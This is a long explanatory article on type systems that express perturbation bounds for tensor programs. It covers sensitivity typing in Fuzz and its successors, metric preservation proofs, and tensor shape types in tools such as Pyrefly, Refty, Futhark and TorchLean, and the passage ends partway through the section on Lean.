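# Sensitivity and robustness types for tensor programs: how types can express perturbation bounds

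## What is a perturbation bound, and what could a type say about one?

A perturbation bound guarantees that if a function's input changes by at most one stated amount, its output changes by at most another. Engineers want such guarantees for neural networks, which are used to recognise images, steer vehicles and flag malicious code, because a small change to a trained network's input can have a large effect on its output. A sensitivity type is one way to write the guarantee in the program itself, next to the ordinary description of what a function takes and returns. Software can then check the guarantee before the program runs.

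Tensor programs operate on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a list, a table, or a stack of tables. A neural network is a chain of operations on tensors. Most of these operations are multiplications by large matrices of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A classifier is a network that computes one score per class and reports the class with the highest score.

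The problem became widely known through image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network recognised correctly and searched for the smallest alteration that would change its answer. They found one for every image and every network they tried, and the alterations were hard to see. One small network for handwritten digits misread 2% of clean test images, 2.2% of images with random noise of the same size, and all of the images with the alterations found by the search. Testing is therefore weak evidence about the worst case, since thousands of random alterations may not include a harmful one.

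Thirteen years later, even image classifiers trained specifically to resist such changes remain vulnerable. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares these classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They classify 50–84% of clean images correctly, but only 26–64% when an attack program may shift each pixel value by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255. Changes that aren't malicious can also reduce accuracy. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, found that a glass-like blur alone cut the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.

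The bound one would want has a short formula, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, take as their starting point. For a network f and an input x:

for all x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ.

Here ε (epsilon) is the permitted change to the input, δ (delta) is the tolerated change to the output, and the double bars denote size. The words "for all" cover infinitely many inputs, almost none of which occur in any dataset. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network therefore cannot learn the property from data alone.

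### Measuring a change

A change to the input, or to the weights, is a perturbation, and its size depends on the ruler. A norm is such a ruler for vectors and tensors. Three of them recur throughout the subject:

- L1 adds the absolute entries: ‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + … + |vₙ|.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + vₙ²).
- L∞ takes the largest absolute entry: ‖v‖∞ = max |vᵢ|.

If every pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image with values between 0 and 1 is brightened by 0.1, the perturbation has size 0.1 in L∞, 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1. Turning a single black pixel white has size 1 in all three norms. The brightened image is therefore closer to the original in L∞ but farther from it in L2, so whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses L∞ for its standard example, in which each pixel may differ from the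 original by at most 0.1.

A metric is more general than a norm. It is a rule that gives the distance d(x, x′) between any two values of a type, whether or not they are tensors. Every norm yields a metric, d(x, x′) = ‖x − x′‖. A value must be at distance 0 from itself, the distance between two values must be the same in both directions, and going through a third value must never be shorter than going directly. *A Semantic Account of Metric Preservation* (Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2017) relaxes the textbook definition by allowing infinite distances, which suit values that no finite change connects, and by allowing two different values to be at distance 0.

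### Sensitivity

A function f has sensitivity s if, for all inputs x and x′,

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ s · d(x, x′).

The distance on the left is between outputs, and the distance on the right is between inputs. Any number s that satisfies the inequality is a sensitivity, and the smallest such number is the Lipschitz constant. A sensitivity s gives the bound δ = s · ε at every input and for every ε.

For the function 3x, the outputs are exactly three times as far apart as the inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 3. The numbers 4 and 100 are also valid sensitivities, but they give looser bounds than necessary. The function max(0, x), which neural networks often use under the name ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Its sensitivity is 1 because two positive inputs stay the same distance apart, two negative inputs both become 0, and two inputs on opposite sides of 0 move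 closer together.

The attempt fails for x². Because x² − x′² = (x + x′)(x − x′), the stretching factor is |x + x′|, which grows without limit, so no finite s works for the whole real line. A step from 0 to 0.1 moves the output by 0.01, while a step of the same length from 100 to 100.1 moves it by 20.01. On the interval from 0 to 1, though, the factor never exceeds 2, and x² has sensitivity 2 there. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also defines the constant over a given region, as the least upper bound on the ratio of output change to input change over pairs of points in that region. Attention, the central operation in language models, also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. It has no finite Lipschitz constant either, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

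Sensitivities multiply when one function feeds another. Suppose f has sensitivity s and g has sensitivity t. Then

d(g(f(x)), g(f(x′))) ≤ t · d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ t · s · d(x, x′),

so the composed function has sensitivity s · t. Albarghouthi's smallest example of a network is max(0, 2x + 1). The inner part doubles distances (adding 1 shifts both points equally), ReLU contributes a factor of 1, and the whole has sensitivity 2.

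The product is always a valid bound, but it can be larger than the true Lipschitz constant. For example, applying ReLU to −max(0, x) gives 0 for every input, because −max(0, x) is never positive. The true constant is therefore 0, but the rule gives 1 · 1 = 1. The gap can grow with every layer. Szegedy and colleagues computed L2 bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The product of these bounds is roughly 790,000, before any allowance for the network's normalisation steps. Szegedy and colleagues stress that a large bound does not show whether harmful perturbations exist, although a small one rules them out.

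### Types, checkers and soundness

Most programming languages sort values into types. The number 7 has the type Int (whole number), the text "cat" has the type String, and a function that counts the letters in a text has the type String → Int, meaning that it takes a String and returns an Int. A type system consists of types and typing rules, which determine the type of a compound expression from the types of its parts. For example, if f has type A → B and a has type A, then f(a) has type B.

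A type checker is a program that applies these rules to another program's source code without running it, starting with the smallest expressions and working outwards. It accepts length("cat") + 1, because length("cat") is an Int and the sum of two Ints is an Int. It rejects length(7), because length takes a text and no rule allows a number in its place.

Soundness makes this worth the trouble. It is a theorem about the type system as a whole, which guarantees that whatever the checker accepts holds for every run on every input, whereas a test covers only one run. However, a sound checker also rejects some harmless programs. For example, an expression that returns 5 if 1 equals 1, and the text "five" otherwise, always returns a number. A simple checker still rejects it, because it compares the types of the two branches without working out which branch will run.

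The composition rule for sensitivities has the same form as a typing rule. It needs only one number for each part, not the part's internal details, and it may overestimate the sensitivity of the whole but never underestimates it. Jason Reed and Benjamin Pierce used this observation to design a language, later named Fuzz, in which function types include a sensitivity. Its soundness theorem is metric preservation, which Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues later proved by interpreting programs as functions between metric spaces. For Fuzz, "every run" means every pair of runs, because a sensitivity compares a program's outputs on two inputs.

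### Three statements that are easy to confuse

Papers and product descriptions use "robust" for several claims. Here, F is the function that computes a classifier's scores, and c is one input, such as a photograph.

- A global score bound: for all x and x′, ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.
- A local score bound at c: for all x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, ‖F(x) − F(c)‖ ≤ δ.
- A stable label at c: for all x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, the highest-scoring class of F(x) is that of F(c).

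A global score bound implies a local one at every input, with δ = L · ε, but a local bound does not imply a global one. The function x² changes by at most 0.21 within 0.1 of the point 1, yet it has no global bound. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a more extreme example, a function that returns x when x is rational and 0 otherwise. However far the input moves from 0, the output moves no further, yet the function is discontinuous everywhere except 0. The same relation holds for controllers, which have no classes. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks a fixed output tolerance around each training point and notes that every violation of it also violates the matching Lipschitz condition, but not vice versa.

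A bound on how much a network's scores change does not guarantee that its label stays the same, and an unchanged label does not imply that the scores changed little. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) imagine a blurry digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. A perturbation that lowers this confidence to 49% barely changes the scores, but it changes the answer to 9. A perturbation that raises it to 91% changes the scores much more and leaves the answer the same.

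They measured this gap in trained networks. They trained small classifiers for clothing images and traffic signs with a penalty for breaking a Lipschitz condition, then used the verifier Marabou to check 200 test images from each set, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. A local score bound with δ = 10 held for 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs, but the correct label was stable for only 34% and 4.5%, respectively. The scores ran from −100 to 100. A tolerance of 10 lets the winning score fall by 10 while a rival rises by 10, so any lead below 20 can disappear. To conclude from a score bound that the label is stable, one has to know the lead, or margin, at that input.

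In the same experiment, the Lipschitz condition with L = 10 held for none of the images. At a distance of 0.1, this condition allows the output to change by at most 1, a tenth of the δ = 10 that the networks met. Any network built from weight matrices and ReLU satisfies the condition for some L, so the result shows only that these networks had Lipschitz constants larger than 10.

A classifier also cannot keep its label constant within a radius ε of every image unless it gives all images the same label. If it could, a series of steps shorter than ε would lead from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog without the label ever changing. Similarly, no useful classifier has a finite sensitivity as a map from images to labels, because two different labels are a fixed distance apart and an arbitrarily small step can cross the boundary between two classes. As Brau and colleagues note, the term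 "Lipschitz classifier" refers to the classifier's score function. A function type annotated with a sensitivity therefore expresses a global bound on how much the scores can change. Claims about one photograph or its label need further information about that photograph.

### What a type would have to record

A type for a tensor program must give the tensor's shape, meaning its list of dimensions, as well as the program's sensitivity, because layers must fit together. For example, a matrix that takes 784 numbers cannot follow a layer that produces 100. Some languages already include shapes in their types. In Vehicle, a language for stating properties of neural networks, an image of a handwritten digit has the type `Tensor Rat [28, 28]`, a 28-by-28 array of rational numbers.

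A perturbation bound has to specify the norm because the sensitivity depends on it. The function x + y has sensitivity 1 under the L1 norm on the pair (x, y), √2 under L2, and 2 under L∞. If one layer has a guarantee in L2 and the next layer's guarantee assumes L∞, the first guarantee has to be converted to L∞ before the two can be combined.

A range of values is optional, but operations such as x² need one because their sensitivity is finite only on a bounded set. In the Vehicle code that Cordeiro and colleagues print, the requirement that every pixel lie between 0 and 1 is a condition separate from the type. The type itself could include this requirement if it were a refinement type, which restricts an ordinary type by a logical condition on its values.

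Put together, and in a notation invented for illustration, a digit classifier might carry this type:

`Tensor [28, 28] in L2, entries in [0, 1]  →  Tensor [10] in L2, with sensitivity 5`

A reader could tell from this line that a perturbation of L2 size 0.1 between any two valid images moves the ten scores by at most 0.5. Fuzz has types for the sensitivity and Vehicle has types for the shape, but no released language appears to combine shapes, norms and sensitivities for whole networks.

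## How does a type system track sensitivity?

Fuzz derives a function's sensitivity by adding up how strongly the function's body depends on each variable. Reed and Pierce (2010) designed it for differential privacy in *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*. Differential privacy is a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. The publisher adds enough random noise to each statistic to hide the largest effect one person's record can have, so the amount needed is proportional to the statistic's sensitivity. For example, the number of hospital patients over 40 changes by at most 1 when one patient joins or leaves, so its sensitivity is 1. Multiplying the count by 1,000 multiplies both the sensitivity and the required noise by 1,000.

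The sensitivity rules apply to any type with a metric, not only to databases. For real numbers, the metric is |x − x′|.

### Adding up the uses of a variable

While it checks an expression, an ordinary type checker keeps a list of the available variables and their types, called the context. Fuzz adds a number to each entry. The entry x :ᵣ τ means that x has type τ and that the expression may have sensitivity r to x. The number is positive and may be ∞, which allows the result to change by any amount. For example, the statement

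x :₂ ℝ, y :₃ ℝ ⊢ e : ℝ

means that if x and y are real numbers, then e is a real number too, with sensitivity 2 to x and 3 to y.

Fuzz has two function arrows. A function of type τ ⊸ σ has sensitivity 1, and a function of type τ → σ can have any sensitivity, including ∞. Fuzz expresses other finite sensitivities by scaling the metric on the input type. The type !ₛτ has the same values as τ, but the distances between them are s times as large. A function on real numbers with sensitivity 2 at most doubles the distance between two inputs, so its outputs are no farther apart than the inputs are in !₂ℝ, and it has type !₂ℝ ⊸ ℝ.

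Four rules do most of the work:

- **Variable.** The expression x has type τ if the context contains x :ᵣ τ with r ≥ 1.
- **Function.** If e has type σ in a context that contains x :₁ τ, then λx. e, the function that takes x and returns e, has type τ ⊸ σ.
- **Application.** If f has type τ ⊸ σ and a has type τ, then f(a) has type σ. Its context is the sum of the contexts of f and a, so a variable that occurs in both gets the sum of its two numbers.
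- **Scaling.** If e has type τ, then !e has type !ₛτ, and every number in its context is multiplied by s.

The variable rule allows numbers above 1 because a function with sensitivity 1 also has sensitivity 2. A fifth rule reverses the scaling. In its simplest form, `let !x = y in e` unpacks a value y of type !ₛτ and lets e use x with the number s.

Together these rules show that x + x has sensitivity 2. Addition is a trusted primitive of type ℝ ⊗ ℝ ⊸ ℝ, where ⊗ forms pairs and the distance between two pairs is the sum of the distances between their corresponding components.

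1. The variable rule gives x :₁ ℝ ⊢ x : ℝ for each of the two occurrences of x.
2. Forming a pair adds the contexts of its components, which gives x :₂ ℝ ⊢ (x, x) : ℝ ⊗ ℝ.
3. Addition has sensitivity 1 and uses no variables of its own, so the application rule gives x :₂ ℝ ⊢ x + x : ℝ.
4. The function rule needs a variable with the number 1, but x has the number 2. The programmer therefore introduces an argument y with scaled distances and unpacks it, which gives y :₁ !₂ℝ ⊢ let !x = y in x + x : ℝ.
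5. The function rule now gives λy. let !x = y in x + x the type !₂ℝ ⊸ ℝ.

The result is exact, since x + x = 2x. The same steps also give 2 for x − x, although x − x is always 0, because the rules add the two uses of x even when they cancel.

The product rule for composition also follows. If f has type !ₛA ⊸ B and g has type !ₜB ⊸ C, then in g(!f(!x)), x starts with sensitivity 1. Applying f multiplies this by s, and applying g multiplies the result by t, giving t · s.

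Checking a Fuzz program takes only arithmetic on known numbers. The checker starts at the variables and works outwards, computing the smallest numbers that each expression needs. The programmer writes the function types and marks where the program packs and unpacks scaled values. Reed and Pierce took the idea from linear logic, which treats an assumption as a resource that a proof uses up. Type systems that count uses this way have linear types. One of Reed and Pierce's larger examples is a step of k-means, an algorithm that groups points around k centres. The step computes three noisy totals from the same data, so its type begins with !₃.

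### Two distances for pairs

Fuzz has a second pair type, written &, whose distance is the larger of the two component distances. If the first component moves by 3 and the second by 4, the pair moves by 7 in ℝ ⊗ ℝ, which uses the L1 distance, and by 4 in ℝ & ℝ, which uses the L∞ distance.

The typing rule for a ⊗-pair adds the contexts of its components, while the rule for an &-pair requires both components to type-check in the same context and keeps that context unchanged. Copying x into a ⊗-pair therefore has sensitivity 2, but copying it into an &-pair has sensitivity 1, because the distance between &-pairs is the larger of the component distances and both copies move by the same distance.

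This doesn't lower the sensitivity of x + x. A program can unpack both components of a ⊗-pair at once, but it has to take the components of an &-pair out one at a time. Adding the two components of an &-pair p therefore uses p twice and has sensitivity 2 to p, which is correct because x + y has sensitivity 2 under L∞.

Some operations have a small sensitivity for only one of the two pair types. Union, for example, has sensitivity 1 for ⊗-pairs but not for &-pairs. Reed and Pierce measure the distance between two sets by counting the elements that belong to just one of them. If {b} changes to {a} and {c, d} changes to {c, d, e}, the first set moves by 2, the second by 1, and their union by 3, which equals the sum of the two changes but exceeds the larger one.

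When lists are built from ⊗-pairs, the distance between two lists of equal length is the sum of the distances between corresponding entries, and lists of different lengths are infinitely far apart. Neither pair type gives the L2 distance.

### Metric preservation

Metric preservation is the theorem that connects the numbers in the context to what programs do. Suppose that e type-checks with variables x₁, …, xₙ and numbers r₁, …, rₙ, and that e runs twice, with the values of each xᵢ at distance dᵢ. If the first run finishes with a value v, then the second also finishes with some value v′, and

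d(v, v′) ≤ r₁d₁ + … + rₙdₙ.

In the earlier example with sensitivity 2 to x and 3 to y, moving x by 0.1 and y by 0.2 moves the result by at most 0.8.

Reed and Pierce report that a straightforward attempt to prove this by going through the typing rules one by one fails at function application. In f(a), both the function and the argument can differ between the two runs, but the distance between two functions compares their outputs only at the same argument. Reed and Pierce repaired the proof with a stronger and more technical induction hypothesis.

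Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues avoid the difficulty by translating programs into functions between metric spaces, with one space for each type. They show that every typing rule produces a non-expansive function, meaning one with sensitivity 1. A context becomes a single ⊗-space in which the distance for each variable is multiplied by that variable's number. A function on that space is non-expansive exactly when it satisfies the inequality above.

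For example, the translation of x + x first copies x and then adds the copies. Copying maps the real numbers with doubled distances to ℝ ⊗ ℝ and preserves distances, because 2|x − x′| = |x − x′| + |x − x′|. Addition doesn't increase distances either, so the whole function is non-expansive.

Application now takes one line. If the runs use functions f and f′ and arguments a and a′, the triangle inequality gives

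d(f(a), f′(a′)) ≤ d(f(a), f(a′)) + d(f(a′), f′(a′)) ≤ d(a, a′) + d(f, f′).

The space for the type τ ⊸ σ contains only non-expansive functions by construction, so f is non-expansive and the first term is small. The second term is small by the definition of distance between functions. The last step of the proof is to show that running a program doesn't change its mathematical meaning, so the inequality also holds for the values the program returns.

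A recursive program may never finish. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues treat nontermination as an extra outcome, infinitely far from every value. So if the bound on the distance between two runs' outputs is finite, either both runs finish or neither does. They build a recursive function as the limit of a sequence of approximations. The first never finishes, the second finishes on inputs that need no recursive call, and each later one allows one more level of calls.

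The bounds must still hold in the limit, but with a badly chosen metric they may not. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues construct a metric for which every approximation is non-expansive but the limit is not. They therefore require that if two sequences stay within distance r of each other at every stage, their limits are also within r. They call spaces with this property metric CPOs, after the complete partial orders that describe such limits, and prove that all of Fuzz's types have the property.

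The translation also led to a better typing rule. In the original Fuzz, a recursive function can have a finite sensitivity to its own argument. Examples are `map`, which applies a function to every entry of a list, and insertion sort. However, every variable that the function takes from the surrounding program gets the number ∞, because the checker doesn't know how many calls will use it. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues found that this number can be finite if the function's body has a sensitivity r < 1 to the recursive function itself. Each level of calls then contributes r times as much as the one before, and the total factor is

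1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

For r = 1/2, the factor is 2. The example is a list type in which differences count for less the further down the list they occur. The improved rule doesn't help for ordinary lists, because they give every entry the same weight.

### Products and branches

Multiplying two variables has no finite sensitivity, unlike multiplying by a fixed number. When x changes by d, the product x · y changes by |y| · d, and |y| can be arbitrarily large. The only sound Fuzz type for general multiplication is therefore ℝ → ℝ → ℝ. Applying a function with the ordinary arrow multiplies the sensitivities in its argument's context by ∞, so x · y has infinite sensitivity to both variables.

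A neural network layer with fixed weights therefore has finite sensitivity under these rules, since it only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results. The rules give ∞ if the weights are also variables, or if the layer multiplies two values that both depend on the input, as attention does. As with x², limiting the range of the values would make the sensitivity finite, but the type ℝ doesn't specify a limited range.

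Branches fail for a different reason. In Fuzz, the values true and false are infinitely far apart. A function that takes a Boolean can therefore return any two values without violating its sensitivity. The comparison x > 0, on the other hand, has infinite sensitivity to x for the same reason as a map from images to labels: an arbitrarily small change can flip its answer. If a programmer writes ReLU as

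`if x > 0 then x else 0`

then the condition contributes ∞, the first arm contributes 1, and the sum is ∞. The true Lipschitz constant is 1.

The rule is conservative for good reason, since the program `if x > 0 then 1 else 0` has the same structure and jumps by 1 at zero. To distinguish the two programs, a checker would have to compare what the branches return at the point where the condition changes, which the Fuzz rule doesn't do.

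In `if b then 5 else 7`, neither arm uses b, but changing b still changes the result by 2. If b is given sensitivity 0, the bound on this change is 0 times the infinite distance between true and false, so that product must not equal 0. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues define it as ∞ and point out that the original work, which defined it as 0, had overlooked the issue. The original typing rules allowed only positive sensitivities.

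The usual workaround is a trusted primitive. The language designer adds ReLU as a built-in function of type ℝ ⊸ ℝ and proves its sensitivity by hand, and the type checker then accepts it. Reed and Pierce did the same for sorting. Their primitive `cswp` takes a pair of numbers and returns the smaller one first. Its implementation would branch, but both branches give the same result when the numbers are equal, so `cswp` has sensitivity 1 on ⊗-pairs. Insertion sort written with `cswp` then type-checks with sensitivity 1.

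ReLU doesn't need its own primitive in this language. The second component of cswp(x, 0) is max(0, x), and Fuzz's rules give it sensitivity 1. Reed and Pierce don't write ReLU this way, but they list the same function, in the form (x + |x|)/2, as an example with sensitivity 1. If |x| is a primitive with sensitivity 1, the rules also give this form sensitivity 1, because the two uses of x add up to 2 and the division halves the total.

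*Continuity Analysis of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2010) handles such branches directly. Its analysis automatically checks whether a program computes a continuous function, one whose output changes arbitrarily little if the input changes little enough. A later overview, *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012), explains the rule for branches using the absolute value function, which returns x or −x depending on the sign of x. The analysis first proves that each arm is continuous. It then identifies the states in which a tiny perturbation could flip the condition, here x = 0, and checks that both arms give the same result there. The same test accepts ReLU, because its two arms, x and 0, are equal at x = 0, and rejects the program that jumps from 0 to 1.

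Continuity alone doesn't give a perturbation bound. The function eˣ is continuous but has no finite sensitivity. *Proving Programs Robust*, a follow-up by Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, therefore proves that changing a program's input by ε changes its output by at most K · ε, where K may depend on the size of the input but not on its values. The proof bounds the slope of the function that the program computes along each path. For example, in a graph with N edges, changing the length of each edge by ε changes the shortest distance between two points by at most N · ε.

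This precision makes checking harder. Checking that two pieces of code agree at a boundary requires reasoning about what they compute, which a theorem prover can often, but not always, do automatically. Fuzz leaves this reasoning to whoever adds a primitive. That is reasonable for neural networks, because the same few functions, such as ReLU, occur in nearly every network and their sensitivities need to be proved only once.

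### Sensitivities that depend on a size

Many programs have a finite sensitivity that no single number can express. Arquez, Toro and Tanter (2023), in *Gradual Sensitivity Typing*, give the example of a function that multiplies v by a whole number n through repeated addition:

`scale 0 v = 0`
`scale n v = v + scale (n − 1) v`

Its sensitivity to v is n. Since n can be any whole number, Fuzz has to assign ∞.

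DFuzz, which Hsu, Narayan and Pierce developed with colleagues, removes this limit by allowing types to mention sizes and loop counts. In DFuzz, `scale` has the type

∀i. ℕ[i] → ℝ ⊸ᵢ ℝ.

The type ℕ[i] contains only the number i, and ⊸ᵢ marks a function with sensitivity i. The whole function type therefore means that, for every i, if the first argument is i, the function has sensitivity i to the second.

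The checker now has to compare formulas as well as numbers. The first line of `scale` requires sensitivity 0 when i = 0. The second line uses v once directly and i − 1 times through the recursive call, so the checker must confirm that 1 + (i − 1) = i. The programmer has to write the size variables and formulas in the types, which Arquez and colleagues consider a burden. They also note that DFuzz must fall back on ∞ if nothing is known about n until the program runs.

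### Recording sensitivities in values

Fuzz and DFuzz both need a type checker that counts uses of variables, which most languages don't have. *Forte* (Abuah, 2026) surveys these systems and credits the language Solo with showing that this machinery is unnecessary. Solo attaches sensitivities to values instead of variables. The program has a fixed set of data sources, and each value's type includes a sensitivity environment, a list of numbers giving the value's sensitivity to each source.

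If x comes directly from source a and does not depend on source b, its environment is (1, 0). Addition adds environments entry by entry, so x + x has the environment (2, 0), the same result as in Fuzz. A program may copy x freely because the second use is counted when the copies are combined. Solo works inside ordinary Haskell, a functional language, so Haskell's own type checker verifies the environments. The programmer declares the sources and writes the environments in type signatures.

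Jazz is closer to Fuzz. Abuah describes it as a combination of linear types with latent effects. An effect is latent if a function's type records it but the checker applies it only when the program calls the function, not when it defines it. If a function's body uses a variable from the surrounding program, the function's type lists that variable and the function's sensitivity to it.

### Checks while the program runs

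Sometimes a programmer knows that a sensitivity is small, but the type checker cannot prove it. For these cases, Arquez and colleagues designed GSoul, a language in which the programmer can write "?" for an unknown sensitivity. The checker accepts the program if some value of "?" would make it correct, and GSoul checks that assumption at run time.

In GSoul, `scale` can return a number with unknown sensitivity to v. If a function f accepts only arguments with sensitivity up to 10, both f(scale(10, x)) and f(scale(11, x)) pass the type checker. When the program runs, the number of recursive calls is known, and the second expression stops with an error.

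The programmer can also give a range of sensitivities. For example, suppose a list contains x multiplied by 1, 2 and 3. A conventional type has to declare the worst case, 3, for every entry, so a function that allows only sensitivity 2 cannot take the first entry, although that entry has sensitivity 1. With a range from 1 to 3, the checker accepts a function that allows sensitivity 3 without a run-time check, rejects one that allows less than 1, and postpones the decision until run time for anything in between.

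These checks weaken metric preservation because a program might stop with an error on one input and finish on a nearby one. In general, the theorem therefore covers only pairs of runs that both finish. Arquez and colleagues prove that the stronger version, in which one run finishes if the other does, holds when all ranges are bounded. Even then, the checks may detect an excessive sensitivity only when the program runs, so someone who wants a bound before deploying a network still lacks one for any part marked "?".

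### Programs that change memory

In all the type systems above, a value never changes once the program has computed it, so a statement about its sensitivity stays true. Much practical code, however, overwrites values in memory, such as a running total. *Fuzzi* (Zhang, Roth and colleagues, 2019) adapts Fuzz's types to a language with assignment, where a variable receives a new sensitivity whenever the program assigns to it. But that language has no references, so two names can never refer to the same memory location.

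Forte, published in September 2026, allows such references in Rust. Like Solo, it records an environment with one number per source. Suppose a program limits each number in a table to the interval from lo to hi and adds up the results. Replacing one row changes the sum by at most hi − lo. Adding this sum to an empty total changes the total's environment from (0, 0, 0) to (hi − lo, 0, 0).

Such updates would be unsound if two names could refer to one location. In Abuah's example, a function adds q to p and declares that q stays the same. If a program passes a variable x with sensitivity 1 for both, x doubles and its sensitivity becomes 2, but the declaration about q still gives x sensitivity 1. Rust already forbids this call, because its compiler allows only one reference at a time through which a program can change a location. Abuah uses this property to prove metric preservation for Forte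 and shows that the theorem fails without it.

Forte is an ordinary Rust library that works with Flux, an existing checker for refinement types in Rust, so it needs no type checker of its own. Flux turns each claim about an environment into inequalities and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas about numbers. It also infers most loop invariants, which are facts that hold after every pass through a loop, such as "after i passes, the sensitivity is at most i · (hi − lo)". The programmer writes a signature for each function. In Abuah's case studies, which reimplement parts of the privacy library OpenDP, 23 of 131 lines were signatures, and the solver needed two hints besides these. Checking all 64 functions in Forte's library and the case studies took 0.41 seconds on a laptop.

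Flux on its own can't establish sensitivity, because it proves statements about single runs and sensitivity compares two. Forte therefore uses Verus, another verification tool for Rust, to prove the stated sensitivity of each deterministic primitive, in a collection of 43 theorems and lemmas. Earlier systems simply trusted their primitives, which is risky because deployed privacy libraries have contained wrong constants. A further theorem extends metric preservation to every program that Flux accepts within a restricted part of Rust. Some trust is still needed, because this theorem relies on a simplified model of Flux, and Abuah checked only by inspection that the code of each primitive matches the function in its theorem.

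One case study shows that the choice of primitives affects the bound. To estimate a quantile, a program counts how many rows lie at or below each of several candidate values. Replacing one row changes each count by at most 1, so a primitive that computes the counts directly has sensitivity 1 in L∞. The program can instead sort the rows into histogram buckets and then compute running totals. Replacing a row can lower one bucket's count by 1 and raise another's by 1, a change of 2 in L1, so the composed program gets sensitivity 2. Both bounds are sound and the two programs compute the same counts, but no combination of the smaller steps brings the bound down to 1.

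Like Fuzz, Forte lets conditions depend only on public data, so a ReLU written as a branch on a sensitive number doesn't type-check. Its guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. Flux's formulas have no square root, so Forte has vector types for L1 and L∞ distances but not for L2.

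## How can a type record the shape of a tensor?

In Fuzz, a list of three numbers and a list of a million numbers have the same type. A shape type distinguishes them because it includes the length of every dimension. Each length can be a number or a variable, and variables let one type cover inputs of many sizes. Matrix multiplication, for example, has the type

`matmul : ∀ m k n. Tensor [m, k] → Tensor [k, n] → Tensor [m, n]`

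The repeated k means that the first matrix must have as many columns as the second has rows.

At each call, the type checker works out what the variables stand for. Suppose a program multiplies a table of 1,000 observations, with 3 features each, by a 3-by-1 matrix of coefficients. The first argument gives m = 1000 and k = 3, the second gives k = 3 and n = 1, and the result has shape [1000, 1]. If the coefficient matrix has shape [4, 1] instead, k would have to be both 3 and 4, so the checker rejects the program without doing the multiplication.

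*Refty* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 175 bugs in programs that use TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Mismatched shapes caused 24 of them. A shape checker doesn't catch mistakes such as multiplying two 3-by-3 matrices in the wrong order, because the shapes still fit.

### Symbols, solvers and values in types

Users of PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks, usually track tensor shapes in comments. Pyrefly, an open-source Python type checker from Meta, can replace these comments with types. In Pyrefly's *Tensor Shapes*, the type `Tensor[[B, T, D]]` describes a tensor whose three dimensions have the symbolic lengths B, T and D. A length can also be a formula, such as `4 * D`. The programmer annotates the inputs and outputs of functions, and Pyrefly infers the shapes in between.

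To do this, Pyrefly needs a shape rule for each library operation. A type like the one for `matmul` is enough for some operations, but others need a small program that computes the output shape from the input shape. PyTorch's `repeat`, for example, copies a tensor along each dimension a given number of times. Its rule multiplies the lengths, so repeating a tensor of shape [2, 3] by (4, 1, 2) gives shape [4, 2, 6]. These rules never use the tensor's entries. OCANNL's *Shape Inference After the Boilerplate*, a literature survey, traces this separation of shapes from data to Jay and Cockett's work on "shapely types", which predates deep learning.

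Pyrefly reached version 1.0 in May 2026, but its shape checking is still experimental. The shape checking worked only for PyTorch when *Talk: Tensor Shapes in the Type System* (2026) presented it. Later releases added rules for NumPy and JAX, two other array libraries. Users who haven't configured Pyrefly see no shape errors, because its basic mode hides them.

Refty, a tool by Gao and colleagues, uses refinement types and an SMT solver. Its type for matrix multiplication requires both inputs to have two dimensions of positive length and the same kind of entries. The first input must also have as many columns as the second has rows. Refty reads the graph of a model's operations rather than the Python source code, along with a list of permitted values for each setting, such as the batch size. The solver finds the combinations of values that violate a condition.

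Gao and colleagues compared Refty's answers with what happened when they ran each model on one batch of data. Across five single operations and five complete models, Refty found every error and raised no false alarms. In a separate test on 270 versions of a TensorFlow program, each with a shape error, Refty found the error in all 270, while Pythia, an earlier checker, found it in 33. Gao and colleagues chose the settings themselves and wrote the types for more than 70 operations by hand, so a type could still contain a mistake that the tests didn't trigger.

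Dependent types go further by allowing a type to contain a value from the program. Futhark, a functional language for array programs on graphics processors, has a restricted form of them. Its function `iota` takes a number n and returns an array of n integers:

`iota : (n: i64) -> [n]i64`

The argument of `iota` appears in the type of its result, so `iota x` has type `[x]i64`. Futhark originally allowed only variables and constants as sizes, so the type checker treated the size of `iota (x+y)` as unknown. Futhark's developers (2023) described an extension that allows almost any expression as a size. But Futhark's developers (2025) reported that size types were a particularly rich source of edge cases and compiler bugs. Even if the type system is proved sound, a bug in the checker can let a bad program through.

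Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, has full dependent types. TorchLean, a system for verifying neural networks in Lean, uses them for shapes. In TorchLean's *Tensors, Shapes, and DTypes*, the definition of a shape has two cases:

`Shape ::= scalar | dim(n, Shape)`

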